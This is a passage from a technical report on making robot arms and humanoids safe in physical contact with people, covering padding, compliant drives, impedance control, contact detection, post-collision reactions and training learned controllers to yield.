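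For the running example, a simple solution is to monitor two zones with different speed limits. The arm may move at no more than 0.13 m/s within 10 cm of the bench, or slower if the measurements require it, and faster above that height. If the slower limit applied to the whole workspace, every pick would take as long as the 7.7-second move calculated above. A reach limit must also keep the arm away from the worker's head, since a network could raise the gripper higher than in any demonstration.

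Contact points are harder to bound than speed. A network may lower the part with a corner facing down, or bring the robot's forearm close enough to the bench to trap a hand. The elbow's position can vary too, and an equation like the one fitted to the UR10e holds for only one posture. Testing three elbow positions and three directions of impact would turn 27 combinations of position and speed into 243. Restricting the joints' movement and using a gripper that covers the part's edges would reduce the number of cases to test.

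Most of these tests don't need the network. A short program can drive the arm into the measuring device at the highest permitted speed, in the postures expected to give the highest forces. But the engineer must repeat some contacts with the network running, because it may keep sending targets below the hand after the impact. In Svarny and colleagues' tests, the UR10e bounced, which kept the contact brief, but an engineer can't rely on that reaction until the arm has shown it under the learned controller.

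DGUV calls for new measurements after a program change. Retraining a network can change its movements more than editing a taught point does, so it should count as a program change unless the earlier tests covered everything the monitored limits allow. If they did, the force measurements remain valid for the new network as long as the arm, gripper and parts are the same. The engineer has to repeat the measurements if the tests covered only the movements the old network made.

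## Making an arm yield: joints, drives, padding and force control

The arm in the running case is limited to about 0.13 m/s when approaching a clamped hand, and its motors can still press with 500 newtons however slowly it moves. A yielding arm can ease both problems. Changes to the arm's body can lower the first peak of force, which passes too quickly for software to affect much, and software can reduce the push that follows.

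### Building a body that gives way

Lighter links directly lower the arm's reflected inertia. A light arm can still be strong. Lens and colleagues list a payload of 147 newtons (15 kg) for the DLR Lightweight Robot III, slightly more than the arm's own weight. But thin links and compact gears bend more under load, so to place a part accurately, the arm needs extra joint sensors and a controller that corrects for the bending.

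Padding acts as a soft spring between the arm and the person. FANUC's CR-35iA, a collaborative arm with a payload of 35 kg, has a soft cover over its metal body. If the gripper in the running case had a pad with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the pad and a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m would have a combined stiffness of 18,750 N/m, a quarter of the hand's own. By the collision formula, this halves the peak force, so the speed limit over a clamped hand rises from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. The pad must be able to compress by 5.6 mm without bottoming out, and that thickness makes it harder to reach into a crowded bin. The pad also doesn't cover the part in the gripper or limit the force of a sustained push.

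A series elastic joint has a spring between the gearbox and the link. The controller measures how far the spring has deflected and calculates the force from that. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that Rethink Robotics launched in 2012, had these joints. The springs made its arms slower and less precise, because a link on a spring sags under load and swings after a quick stop. Whether the spring protects a person depends on how stiff it is compared with the body part the arm hits, as the dispute over soft joints showed.

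A variable-stiffness joint has a second motor that adjusts the spring, so the arm can be soft while it crosses the shared space and stiff while it places the part. The arms of David, a humanoid built at DLR, work this way. The extra motors and mechanisms add weight, cost and parts that can fail. The adjustment is also too slow to help during a blow lasting a few milliseconds, so the controller has to soften the joint beforehand.

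Low gear ratios make an arm backdrivable, so a push on the link easily turns the motor. AthenaZero, the two-armed robot with an effective mass close to that of a human arm, is an example. Low ratios also reduce the load that a given motor can hold. With a ratio of 10 instead of 100, a motor needs ten times the torque to hold the same load, and therefore about ten times the current. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would produce about 100 times as much heat. Designers have to fit larger motors or accept a weaker arm.

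Tendon drives pull on the joints with cables, so the motors can sit near the base. Lens and colleagues simulated their BioRob arm with and without tendons, and with stiff and elastic transmissions. In each simulation, the arm hit an object as stiff as a human neck at about 6 m/s, with the motors at full voltage. The table gives the peak forces.

| | Stiff transmission | Elastic transmission |
|---|---|---|
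| **Motors in the joints** | 822 N | 700 N |
| **Motors near the base, with tendons** | 334 N | 179 N |

Moving the motors helped much more than adding springs. With the motors in the joints, adding springs raised the arm's kinetic energy at impact from 24 to 30 joules, because the links could move faster than the motors. The tendons didn't have to be very soft. Making them 80 times as stiff as the real ones raised the peak force from 179 to only 243 newtons. The disadvantages are that tendons spanning several joints add friction and that this arm can carry only 2 kg.

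NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, combines several of these methods. 1X's *NEO* page lists a weight of 66 lb (30 kg), low-inertia tendon drives with "95% backdrivability", a body of soft polymer lattice and no exposed pinch points. heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use* compares this weight with 57 kg for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 and 70 kg for Figure 02, both older models, and says that industrial robots have to be sturdier. NEO's stated arm payload is 18 lb (8 kg) and its stated accuracy is 1 mm. That accuracy is good enough for handling dishes, but 1 mm is ten times the error allowed in the ABB control benchmark.

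1X also states a Head Injury Criterion below 250, far under the 650 that corresponds to a 5% chance of serious injury. The specification lists a top hand speed of 8 m/s but doesn't give the impact speed for the head injury figure. At 8 m/s, a hand with an assumed effective mass of 1 kg would have 32 joules of kinetic energy, about twice as much as a 30 kg arm at 1 m/s, so a light robot needs a speed limit too.

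Wear is another drawback in a factory. 1X rates the tendon drive for 2 million cycles at its nominal load and 100,000 at three times that load. If a robot made a pick every 10 seconds and each pick counted as one cycle, the drive would last about 700 eight-hour shifts at the nominal load but only about 35 at three times that load.

### Imitating a spring with the motors

A factory that can't replace its arm may be able to make it yield through impedance control (F = M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × displacement). *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, 2024) uses a common version on a Franka arm, whose controller runs 1,000 times a second. Each time, it uses the joint angles to calculate how far the gripper is from its target, multiplies this distance by the stiffness K, and adds a damping force that depends on D. It then converts the total into joint torques and adds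 the torque that supports the arm's weight. This version leaves the arm's physical inertia unchanged, so the engineer chooses only D and K.

Suppose a person slowly pushes the gripper 10 cm away from its target and then lets go. The table compares two stiffness settings for an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg and just enough damping to keep it from overshooting the target.

| | K = 200 N/m | K = 2,000 N/m |
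|---|---|---|
| Force needed to hold the gripper 10 cm away | 20 N | 200 N |
| Energy stored in the imitated spring | 1 J | 10 J |
| Top speed on the way back | 0.13 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Sag if the part is 0.5 kg heavier than the controller assumes | 25 mm | 2.5 mm |

The last row shows the drawback of low stiffness. At 200 N/m, underestimating the part's weight by half a kilogram leaves the gripper 2.5 cm too low. An engineer can avoid much of this drawback by choosing a different stiffness for each direction. The arm at the bench could be soft vertically, where it might press on a hand, and stiff horizontally, where it has to place the part accurately.

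If a hand 3 cm thick lies where the part should go, the part stops 3 cm short of its target. Once at rest, the arm presses with 6 newtons at the softer setting and 60 at the stiffer one, whereas the rigid arm described earlier would reach its 500-newton limit. At either setting, the force grows if the program or network moves the target below the height of the bench, so the engineer has to limit the target's position as well as the stiffness.

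### Passivity and delay

A real spring can't release more energy than it absorbed, and a damper only removes energy. A controller that imitates them faithfully is passive, meaning that it never feeds net energy into a contact. Two passive systems remain stable when they touch. The hand, the bench and the part are all passive or nearly passive, so the arm won't start to shake against them, even though the engineer can't know in advance how stiff they are.

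A delay in the controller can make the arm return more energy than it received. When a person pushes the gripper away from its target, the delayed controller responds to an earlier position, closer to the target, and so resists too weakly. As the gripper returns, the controller responds to a position further out and pushes too hard. Suppose the gripper swings 1 cm to either side of its target, completing two cycles a second, at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. With a delay of 1 millisecond, the imitated spring adds 0.008 joules per cycle, which friction in the joints easily absorbs. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, it adds 0.37 joules per cycle.

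For slow movements, delaying the force of a spring with stiffness K by T seconds acts roughly like negative damping of K × T. At 2,000 N/m and 50 milliseconds, the arm needs at least 100 newton-seconds per metre of real damping to stay passive. A stiffer spring needs proportionally more. One pass through a vision-language-action model takes at least 50 milliseconds, so the fast servo should calculate the spring force, not the network. The network can supply the target.

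Even without delay, a controller loses passivity if it changes the stiffness at the wrong time. In the example above, switching from 200 to 2,000 N/m while the gripper is 10 cm from its target raises the stored energy from 1 to 10 joules, and the motors supply the difference. Moving the target also adds energy. Passivity doesn't limit force, so a heavy arm with a stiff but passive controller can still break a finger.

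### Detecting a contact with a momentum observer

The controller has to detect a contact before it can react to it. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) surveys methods that detect contact using a mathematical model of the arm. The model predicts the torque each joint needs for its current motion, given the links' weight and inertia and the friction in the gears. A sensor in the joint, or the motor current, shows how much torque the motor is delivering. If the predicted and delivered torques differ by 40 newton-metres and the gripper is 0.8 m from the joint, something may be pushing on the gripper with 50 newtons.

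The direct comparison requires the joint's acceleration, and calculating this from measured angles amplifies the noise. A momentum observer compares momentum instead, which needs only the speed. For a single joint, the procedure is as follows:

1. Multiply the joint's inertia by its measured speed to get the actual momentum, p.
2. Take the measured motor torque, subtract the torque that the model attributes to gravity and friction, and add the latest residual, r. The running total of this sum over time is the predicted momentum, p̂.
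3. Calculate the new residual, r = Ko × (p − p̂), where Ko is a gain chosen by the engineer.
4. Report a contact if the residual exceeds a threshold in either direction.

With a perfect model, the residual stays at zero until something touches the arm, then approaches the outside torque at a rate set by the gain. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains that a high gain lets more noise through and can cause false alarms, while a low gain delays the signal and can make the controller miss contacts. Its method adds inertial sensors to avoid this trade-off.

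In the running example, suppose the arm comes down on a clamped hand at 0.13 m/s with an effective mass of 15 kg, and the threshold is 10 newton-metres, or 12.5 newtons at the gripper. With a gain of 50 per second, the residual crosses the threshold after about 8 milliseconds, when the force on the hand is 72 newtons. With a gain of 10 per second, it takes 18 milliseconds, and the force has reached 131 newtons, close to its peak of 138. Both forces are well above the nominal threshold because the residual lags behind the actual force.

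No model is perfect, so the residual is never exactly zero. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains that engineers typically choose the threshold by running the arm without contact for long enough to see how far the residual strays from zero. The run has to be long because a controller that checks every millisecond makes 28.8 million checks in an eight-hour shift. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of five standard deviations would still give about 16 false alarms per shift.

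Bin picking makes this harder because the load keeps changing. A 2 kg part that the model leaves out adds about 16 newton-metres at a joint 0.8 m away, which would trigger an alarm at every pick. The same error occurs if the controller assumes one 2 kg part and the gripper picks up two parts. Raising the threshold to stop these alarms also makes the arm less sensitive to contact with a person's hand.

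The arm also has to touch things to do its job, and setting a part on the bench produces a force much like that of touching a hand. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) runs a momentum observer beneath a learned controller and separates torque from the expected force at the gripper, which a wrist sensor can measure, from torque caused by unexpected contact along the arm. This helps if the robot's elbow hits someone, but not if a hand is under the part, because that force also passes through the wrist. Vorndamme and colleagues likewise say that using joint readings to distinguish the two kinds of force is an open problem.

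With a programmed arm, the height of a contact helps distinguish the bench from an obstacle. The program specifies the height at which the part should reach the bench, so a contact 3 cm higher means that an object is in the way. A learned controller may set parts down at varying heights and doesn't normally signal when it is about to touch the bench, so the engineer would have to get the expected height from a separate measurement.

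Joint readings may also be too few to locate a contact on the arm. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-jointed limb that moves in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position along the limb), but the joints supply only two measurements.

### What the arm can do after contact

Once the controller detects a contact, it can respond in four basic ways. It can brake the arm, usually by cutting motor power and locking the joints. It can hold the arm in place, keeping the motors on and making the current position the new target. It can let the arm go limp, with the motors supplying only enough torque to support the arm's weight. Or it can retract the arm, moving it away in the direction of the contact force.

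According to Vorndamme and colleagues, a stop is the only reaction that safety standards specify. But stopping can leave a hand trapped between the gripper and the bench. The gripper compresses the hand like a spring, and at a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, a gripper that comes to rest 1.8 mm too low presses with about 135 newtons. The locked joints maintain this force and the person can't push the arm away, so somebody has to release the brakes or drive the arm back up.

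*IROS 2022 Experiment Description*, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), reports tests of nine reactions on a Panda, a light arm made by Franka. The arm struck a measuring device set up to imitate the abdomen, calf or forehead at four speeds between 0.04 and 0.25 m/s, with ten trials for each combination. The table gives average results for six of the reactions at 0.25 m/s on the imitation calf. "Stop" means the arm holds its position under power.

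| Reaction | Peak force | Force remaining after 0.5 s | Duration of contact | Distance moved after detection | Top speed after contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 121 N | 54 N | Whole 2 s recording | 4 mm | 0 m/s |
| Go limp | 120 N | 0.1 N | 63 ms | 13 mm | 0.08 m/s |
| Go limp, with motors assisting the push | 121 N | Under 0.1 N | 56 ms | 95 mm | 0.33 m/s |
| Admittance: move away at a speed proportional to the force | 121 N | 0.1 N | 58 ms | 73 mm | 0.76 m/s |
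| Retract in a straight line | 118 N | 0.1 N | 60 ms | 60 mm | 0.21 m/s |
| Stop for 100 ms, then retract | 121 N | 0.1 N | 161 ms | 39 mm | 0.08 m/s |

The arm's reaction made almost no difference to the peak force, which supports the earlier conclusion that detection comes too late to soften the initial impact. After the impact, an arm that stopped kept pressing, while the other reactions released the pressure. The stopped arm's remaining force grew with approach speed, from 4 newtons at 0.04 m/s to 54 newtons at 0.25 m/s.

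The tests show that a person stays trapped after a light arm stops. They don't show that this would injure anyone, because the remaining 54 newtons are well below the 140 allowed on a clamped hand. A heavier arm can press further into the hand before it stops, and can then hold it with much more force.

An arm that moves away after a collision can hit something else on the way. The admittance reaction sent the Panda away at three times its approach speed. Vorndamme and colleagues tested for second contacts by making the arm hit an obstacle above it, with a device that imitated a hand about 3.5 cm below. They judged both admittance reactions too fast. One sent the arm past its own limits, and it braked before reaching the device, while the other hit the device and pressed hard on it. Retracting in a straight line also caused a second contact, but with forces below the limits. Stopping and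 going limp did best overall, though the team based the limits for speed and distance after a contact partly on experience, because injury data were lacking.

The paper turns these results into a framework for choosing a reaction. It sorts reactions into those that stay on the planned path, such as slowing down, those that give up part of the task, and those that abandon the task entirely. Braking, going limp and retracting belong to the last group. The framework describes each situation by the task, the object in the gripper, the type of collision, the person's state and any hazards nearby. For every combination that could occur, the engineer lists the possible injuries and measures whether a candidate reaction stays within the limits.

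In the paper's example, an arm moves an open container of screws across a table. If the arm went limp with assistance from the motors, the container could tip by more than the permitted 10 degrees. A mixed reaction lets the gripper move freely but keeps its orientation fixed, so the container stays level.

Under the framework, the robot should stop when the person can move away and go limp when a body part is trapped. The controller therefore needs information about whether the person is trapped, which Vorndamme and colleagues assume comes from the workstation's design or an additional sensing system. They also assume one robot, one person and one unexpected contact at a time.

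At the bench, the controller can rely largely on the layout to tell whether a hand is trapped. The engineer could have it treat every unexpected contact within 10 cm of the surface as a trapped hand and every higher one as free. But for the arm to go limp safely near the bench, the controller needs an accurate weight for the part being held. If it leaves out a 2 kg part, the arm sinks onto the hand with a force of about 20 newtons. Retracting upwards avoids this, provided nobody is leaning over the gripper. A humanoid has fewer options because it must stay upright while it reacts, a difficulty that *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* (Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin, 2017) also points out.

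### What a yielding arm can't detect

All these methods work with a programmed arm. The springs, pads and tendons are part of the robot's body, and the impedance controller and momentum observer need only a target, joint readings and a model of the arm. A factory could add them without training a neural network, and would still need them if it later installed one.

None of these measures can detect that a person is there. Until the gripper touches the person's hand, the controller moves the arm exactly as it would over an empty bench, so the arm can react only after it has hit them. After contact, the residual shows a torque, which could come from a hand, a misplaced part or the edge of the bin. Even when a person is the cause, the contact could be an accidental collision or a deliberate touch, such as a worker pushing the arm aside. Villani and colleagues call distinguishing the two a main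 challenge.

Sensors that work at a distance can give an earlier warning. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that recent work on physical safety emphasises using perception to avoid collisions, alongside compliant mechanisms. The Italian company Generative Bionics has covered its Gene.01 humanoid with a sensor skin, which the company says detects a person before contact so that the robot can slow down or change its movement (Lrytas, *Pristatytas robotas su „oda“, galinčia užkirsti kelią nelaimei*, 2026). The first tests in a working shipyard are due in early 2027 (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026).

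A sensor that measures only distance would be of limited use in the running case, because the gripper has to approach the bench and the parts on every cycle and the sensor would respond to them as well as to a hand. To slow down for a hand but not for every part, the controller needs to tell them apart before the gripper touches either.

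## Deciding what a network may command and training it to yield

A network that receives camera images might be able to tell a hand from a part before the gripper touches either. When it fails, the force on the hand depends on the kind of command the network sends to the arm and on whether the network was trained to give way or push back.

### What each kind of command can do at contact

Most networks output position targets, so they don't set the contact force. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) points out that a force arises only when an obstacle holds the arm away from its target, and the stiffness determines how hard the arm pushes.

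Suppose the arm in the running case is carrying a part from the bin to the bench at 0.25 m/s, under impedance control with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and traps a hand against the wall of the bin. The robot has just started on the next 0.5 seconds of an action chunk. The gripper stops, but the target keeps moving:

force = stiffness × speed × time = 1,000 N/m × 0.25 m/s × 0.5 s = 125 N

For that half-second the arm follows commands that the network chose before the contact. The resulting force is just below the 140 newtons allowed on a clamped hand, but the calculation leaves out the network's computing time. Computing a chunk could take 0.24 seconds, the longest delay in π0.7's training. If the contact comes just after the cameras have supplied the images for the next chunk, that chunk won't take the contact into account either. The first chunk that does will then start 0.74 seconds after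 the contact, when the force has reached 185 newtons.

The force would be lower if the arm were setting a part down and the network had judged the bench's height correctly. The target would stop at the surface, so a hand 3 cm thick would feel 30 newtons. Neither figure includes the force of the first impact.

The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of command, using the arm's motor limit of 500 newtons and an effective mass of 15 kg.

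| Command held for 0.5 s | Force on a trapped hand | If nothing is in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Position targets, rigid servo (10,000 N/m) | 500 N after 0.2 s | The arm follows its path |
| Position targets, imitated spring (1,000 N/m) | 125 N | The arm follows its path but sags under an unexpected load |
| Joint torques equivalent to 50 N at the gripper | 50 N | The arm accelerates to 1.7 m/s |
| Position targets plus a stiffness of 200 to 2,000 N/m | 25 to 250 N | The arm follows its path, more accurately at high stiffness |

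A torque command can't build up force against an obstacle, but it also doesn't hold the arm to a path. If a person's hand is blocking the arm and they pull it free, the arm shoots forward. The network also has to stabilise the arm, which a servo would otherwise do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which networks that output torques failed to learn a hopping task. However, *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites a study of two-legged robots in which torque-based networks transferred better from simulation to real hardware, though they needed more training.

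A network that outputs stiffness along with its targets can make the robot softer when it predicts contact. In *Imp-ACT* (2026), the network outputs one-second chunks of 50 steps, each with a position, an orientation, a gripper command and one stiffness value for the direction of motion. It runs 50 times a second and averages its overlapping chunks, so it can respond much sooner than a VLA that runs two or three times a second, although the averaging probably delays any sudden drop in stiffness. If someone at the bench unexpectedly puts a hand in the robot's way, the network will already have chosen a stiffness to suit a clear path. *CompVLA* (2026) warns that unexpected contact can cause large, brief forces when a robot uses high stiffness for accuracy.

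*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) finds no consensus on which output is best. According to *Physical AI*, adjustable stiffness helped in wiping a surface but mattered less in following a path. Position targets have a safety advantage because a simple controller can limit their effect. If the impedance controller keeps the target within 5 cm of the gripper, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m limits the sustained push to 50 newtons, whatever the network sends and however late it reacts.

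### Why soft motor gains don't make a soft robot

A network that reads the joint angles can cancel the effect of low motor gains by moving its targets when someone pushes the arm. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, derive a formula for the stiffness that results. For a single joint, it comes to:

effective stiffness = Kp × (1 − s)

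The joint's effective stiffness is Kp(1 − s), where Kp is the position gain and s is how many degrees the network moves the target in the direction of a push for each degree the joint moves. If the network doesn't move the target in response, s is 0 and the gain alone sets the stiffness. If it moves the target 4 degrees against the push for each degree the joint moves, s is −4, and a joint that an engineer has set to 1,000 N/m at the gripper behaves like one of 5,000 N/m. If it moves the target half a degree with the push, s is 0.5 and the stiffness halves.

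Networks that control a humanoid's whole body typically update their targets 50 times a second, fast enough that a person feels the correction as stiffness. A vision-language-action model (VLA) would correct more slowly, so someone pushing the arm might find it soft at first and then feel it push back half a second later.

Reinforcement learning tends to produce a negative s. In the usual method for humanoids, the score is highest when the robot follows a reference motion exactly. Any displacement lowers the score, so the network scores better if it leans into a push. Developers often add random pushes to the training to keep the robot from falling over, but this does not by itself make the robot gentler. The stiff network that Margolis and colleagues used for comparison had met exactly the same forces in training as their soft one. In simulations reported in *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues,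 2026), robots trained without pulls gave way by an average of 10.0 cm under a steady pull of 5 or 10 newtons. Adding pulls to the training reduced this to 6.8 cm.

In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) pushed the wrist of a real Unitree G1 with a hand-held force gauge. The force peaked at 24.6 newtons with a network trained without pushes, and at 51.1 newtons with one trained against forces of up to 30 newtons. The order was reversed in their simulated hugging test, with more than 20 newtons at the hand for the first network and about 13 for the second. Training with pushes can therefore soften a robot, but not reliably.

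Motor gains still have some effect. In *CoTaP*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated a blow to the hand of a standing humanoid. Reducing the gain of the arm joints from 100 to 30 raised the hand's average position error from 9.2 to 11.0 cm. They also used a classical spring law to set the arm torques, with a trained network supplying the targets. With the stiffness set to 100 N/m, a load of 50 newtons should have lowered the hand by 50 cm, but it sank by only about 12 cm, which corresponds to roughly 400 N/m. The arm's range of motion partly limited the movement, and the network compensated for some of the displacement.

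*Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of position gains, likewise concludes that they mainly affect how easily a network learns, and that reinforcement learning can adapt to any gain. Imitation learning worked best with soft, heavily damped gains. Most VLAs learn by imitation, so a factory that uses one can soften the robot's joints without necessarily making it worse at the task. But if operators met resistance while recording demonstrations and moved the target further to overcome it, the network may imitate them and push back against a person's hand.

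### Rewarding a robot for giving way

SoftMimic, a method Margolis and colleagues published in October 2025, changes what the network is rewarded for. It starts with a recording of a human motion, such as picking up a box, fitted to the body of a Unitree G1. Software then works out how the robot should move if something pushed one of its hands during that motion. At a stiffness of 100 N/m, for example, a push of 20 newtons should displace the hand by 20 cm. An inverse kinematics solver looks for a posture that puts the hand there while keeping the feet in place, the robot balanced and the rest of the body close to the original motion. If it finds none, it weakens the push and tries again. The solver takes about a minute to turn a one-minute recording into 40 minutes of altered motions.

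The network then trains in simulation. It receives the original motion, a stiffness setting and the robot's recent joint readings, but no measurement of the push, so it must infer the push from how the joints move. Training rewards it for matching the altered motion, and adds a further reward when the hand's position and force fit those of a spring with the chosen stiffness.

The team trained the network on stiffness settings from 40 to 1,000 N/m, a range determined by sensor noise. The robot could estimate an outside force to within about 4 newtons. At 40 N/m, an error of that size moves the hand by 10 cm, the most the team would accept. The robot's estimate of its hand position was off by about 1 cm, which at 1,000 N/m causes a force error of 10 newtons, also the most they would accept.

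In simulated pushing tests, the soft network kept to its stiffness setting across this range. The 550 N/m measured for the usual network probably understates how firmly it held its posture, because the robot shuffled its feet when pushed and the test counted the shuffling as giving way. Adding the altered motions to the spring reward halved the displacement error at low stiffness.

Margolis and colleagues also simulated three accidents: raising an arm beside a wall, catching a hand on the corner of a table while walking, and hitting a box that was out of place. They report that the compliant robot used about half as much force in a collision as the usual one. With the same network, the robot pushed gently against a tower of blocks at low stiffness and knocked it over at high stiffness.

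This makes the robot less accurate even when nothing touches it. In the box-picking motion, the average joint error rose from 2.0 to 5.0 degrees and the average position error of points on the body from 1.4 to 2.7 cm. In a long dance, the joint error rose from 5.2 to 11.1 degrees, but in walking it hardly changed. The researchers call the increase minor, which is fair for a robot that picks up boxes. It would be too large for fitting parts into a fixture, although an arm bolted to the floor doesn't have to balance while it reaches, as a humanoid does.

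The team showed the real G1 yielding to people and objects, but the stiffness and collision figures come from simulation. They trained a separate network for each motion and applied pushes only to the hands, so the networks were not trained to handle a blow to the elbow.

### Limiting the force or the network's sensitivity

Lu and colleagues trained a single network on about 25 hours of human motion and extended the yielding to the elbows and shoulders. In their training model, a virtual spring and damper pull the hands, elbows and shoulders towards the reference motion. They cap this pull at a limit between 5 and 15 newtons, so the robot doesn't push harder the further someone moves it. Training rewards the network for moving as this model would and reduces the reward if the contact force exceeds the limit by more than 10 newtons. The user can change the limit without retraining the network.

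When the limit on the real G1 was set to 10 newtons, the force gauge measured about 10 newtons in several arm postures, well below the peaks for the two ordinary networks. The researchers also had the robot hug a mannequin covered in pressure sensors, sometimes placing it out of position. The force stayed steady with their network, while the ordinary ones pressed harder or failed to complete the hug. With a limit of 5 newtons, the robot could hold a balloon.

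These measurements come from real hardware, so they are stronger evidence than SoftMimic's simulated forces. The real robot sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons, but that hardly matters when the limit is 10 newtons and the ISO value for a clamped hand is 140. The part's weight is a greater problem for the running case. A 2 kg part weighs about 20 newtons, and a robot that yields to anything above 15 would presumably yield to that weight as it would to a person pulling on its hand, and let the part sink.

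He and Nakamura's method, published in March 2026, acts on the network's sensitivity, the s in the formula for effective stiffness. Earlier developers used a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how much a network's output may change for a given change in its input, to stop humanoids from jittering. They applied the same limit in all directions. Such a constraint can lower the stiffness towards the value set by the motor gain but not below it. He and Nakamura calculate the effective stiffness and penalise the network during training whenever the stiffness exceeds a chosen maximum, which can differ between directions. The network can then learn to move its targets in the direction of a push, making the robot softer than its motor gains alone would.

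Training penalises the network for exceeding the maximum stiffness but does not guarantee that it stays below it, although the researchers describe the maximum as an upper bound. In simulation, they set the maximum for the hand to 200 N/m and applied a steady load of 40 newtons. The hand moved about 10 cm, which means its stiffness was about 400 N/m, twice the maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 N/m, the measured stiffness was about 1,000 N/m. In a separate simulated test of stepping on the spot, the calculated stiffness stayed within its limit throughout. One likely reason the measured and calculated results differ is that the calculation covers only the network's response to the latest joint positions. The network also receives joint speeds and older readings, and can use them to resist a steady load.

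On a real G1, the researchers tied a 2.5 kg weight to the right hand and dropped the weight. The hand came to rest after 1.2 seconds with their method and 2.4 seconds without it. The arm therefore absorbed the jolt better with the method, but the researchers did not measure how hard the arm would press on a person.

### How the trained networks compare

CompliantBot, from November 2026, trains a robot to yield without altered motions or a model of how it should yield. During training, a simulated spring pulls on a randomly chosen part of the body, and the pull weakens if the robot moves towards the spring's anchor. The network earns a reward for reducing the force. When the target force is zero, training removes the reward for following the reference motion during the pull and restores it afterwards, so the robot loses no reward by yielding and earns it again by resuming its task.

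Li and colleagues compared the result with four other networks on a simulated G1, pulling on seven parts of its body in eight directions. The table gives the average distance the robot yielded to steady pulls of 5 and 10 newtons, the share of those trials it completed, and the average force when a 20 N/m spring pulled it.

| Network | Distance yielded | Trials completed | Force from the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
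| Usual tracking network | 10.0 cm | 97.5% | 7.04 N |
| The same, with pulls in training | 6.8 cm | 97.3% | 7.06 N |
| GentleHumanoid | 13.4 cm | 95.3% | 6.89 N |
| SoftMimic | 21.7 cm | 90.9% | 6.95 N |
| CompliantBot | 18.8 cm | 99.8% | 6.56 N |

SoftMimic gave way furthest but failed to complete about one trial in eleven, and a humanoid that loses its balance can hurt someone however soft its arms are. CompliantBot did best overall, but it had an advantage because it was trained with the same kind of spring used in the test. It also reduced force by only 7% compared with the usual network. The difference was larger when a spring pulled on the robot's wrist as it walked, with force averaging 10.3 newtons instead of 13.5. The team filmed a real G1 stepping and turning to follow a person's pull but did not measure the forces.

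*CEER2* (2026) notes that a hand that is equally soft in every direction loses accuracy where the task needs it, and its method lets the user set the stiffness separately for each direction, from 100 to 600 N/m. *CompliantWBC* (2026) extends learned yielding to heavy humanoids, in simulation and on a real robot.

These results don't transfer directly to a conventional arm. Pushing on the G1's limb can turn its motors, so the joint readings change when someone touches it. A conventional arm is rigid and barely moves when pushed, so it needs a force sensor; a network that receives only joint angles would have almost nothing to react to. The tests also didn't measure fast collisions with a person, in which the first peak of force would usually pass before the network could respond.

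### Letting a model propose the stiffness

In two 2026 systems for arms run by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model outputs a suggested stiffness for the arm, and a conventional controller applies it at high speed.

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vision-language-action model (VLA) unchanged, and the VLA outputs chunks of position targets about three times a second. Once or twice a second, a separate vision-language model, ChatGPT-4o-mini, receives two camera images, the instruction and the force readings. It first classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching something, in contact or withdrawing, then proposes a stiffness for each of three directions. An impedance controller that runs 1,000 times a second carries out the motion. If the measured force exceeds a threshold, the controller multiplies the stiffness by a factor as low as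 0.2, without needing new output from either model.

The team tested the system on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg and closing a drawer, with three VLAs older than π0.7. A trial counted as a failure if the force exceeded 30 newtons at three successive checks. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%. These rates are low partly because the force limit was strict and the VLAs had never been trained to be gentle. The adaptor also replaced each VLA's entire low-level controller, so the gain from the model's choice of stiffness can't be separated from the gain from having a spring-like controller at all. On a real Franka arm, the system used a stiffness of 400 to 600 N/m to wipe a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 N/m to push a 3 kg box, and the forces stayed within the limits.

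The vision-language model is instructed to set the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact. This suits a planned contact, such as putting a plug into a socket. It is wrong for unexpected contact with a hand, because the arm is stiffest when no contact is expected. The fast controller has to compensate for this. In the example of the hand against the bin wall, cutting the stiffness from 1,000 to 200 N/m would reduce the force after half a second from 125 newtons to 25. Zhang and colleagues say that the vision-language model is too slow to help protect against abnormal contact.

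PaCo-VLA, in which software corrects the inertia, damping and stiffness that a network proposes, puts stricter conditions on the proposals. The network also identifies the object and the stage of the task. The checking software runs 250 times a second, far more often than the VLA, and does the following:

1. It rejects a proposal that is more than 0.3 seconds old or doesn't fit the current scene, and replaces it with a cautious one that has lower stiffness and more damping.
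2. It restricts each value to a fixed range. For stiffness, the maximum is 2,000 N/m.
3. It raises the damping, or limits any increase in virtual mass, until the arm meets a condition for passivity.
4. It pays for any increase in stiffness or mass from an energy account. Damping adds to the account, and if the balance is too low, the software makes only part of the change.

In the earlier example, raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m with the gripper 10 cm from its target added 9 joules. For this change, the software would deduct 10.8 joules from the account, which includes a 20% safety margin. The account starts with 10 joules and must keep at least 0.5. The other 9.5 joules cover 88% of the change, so the stiffness rises to about 1,780 N/m.

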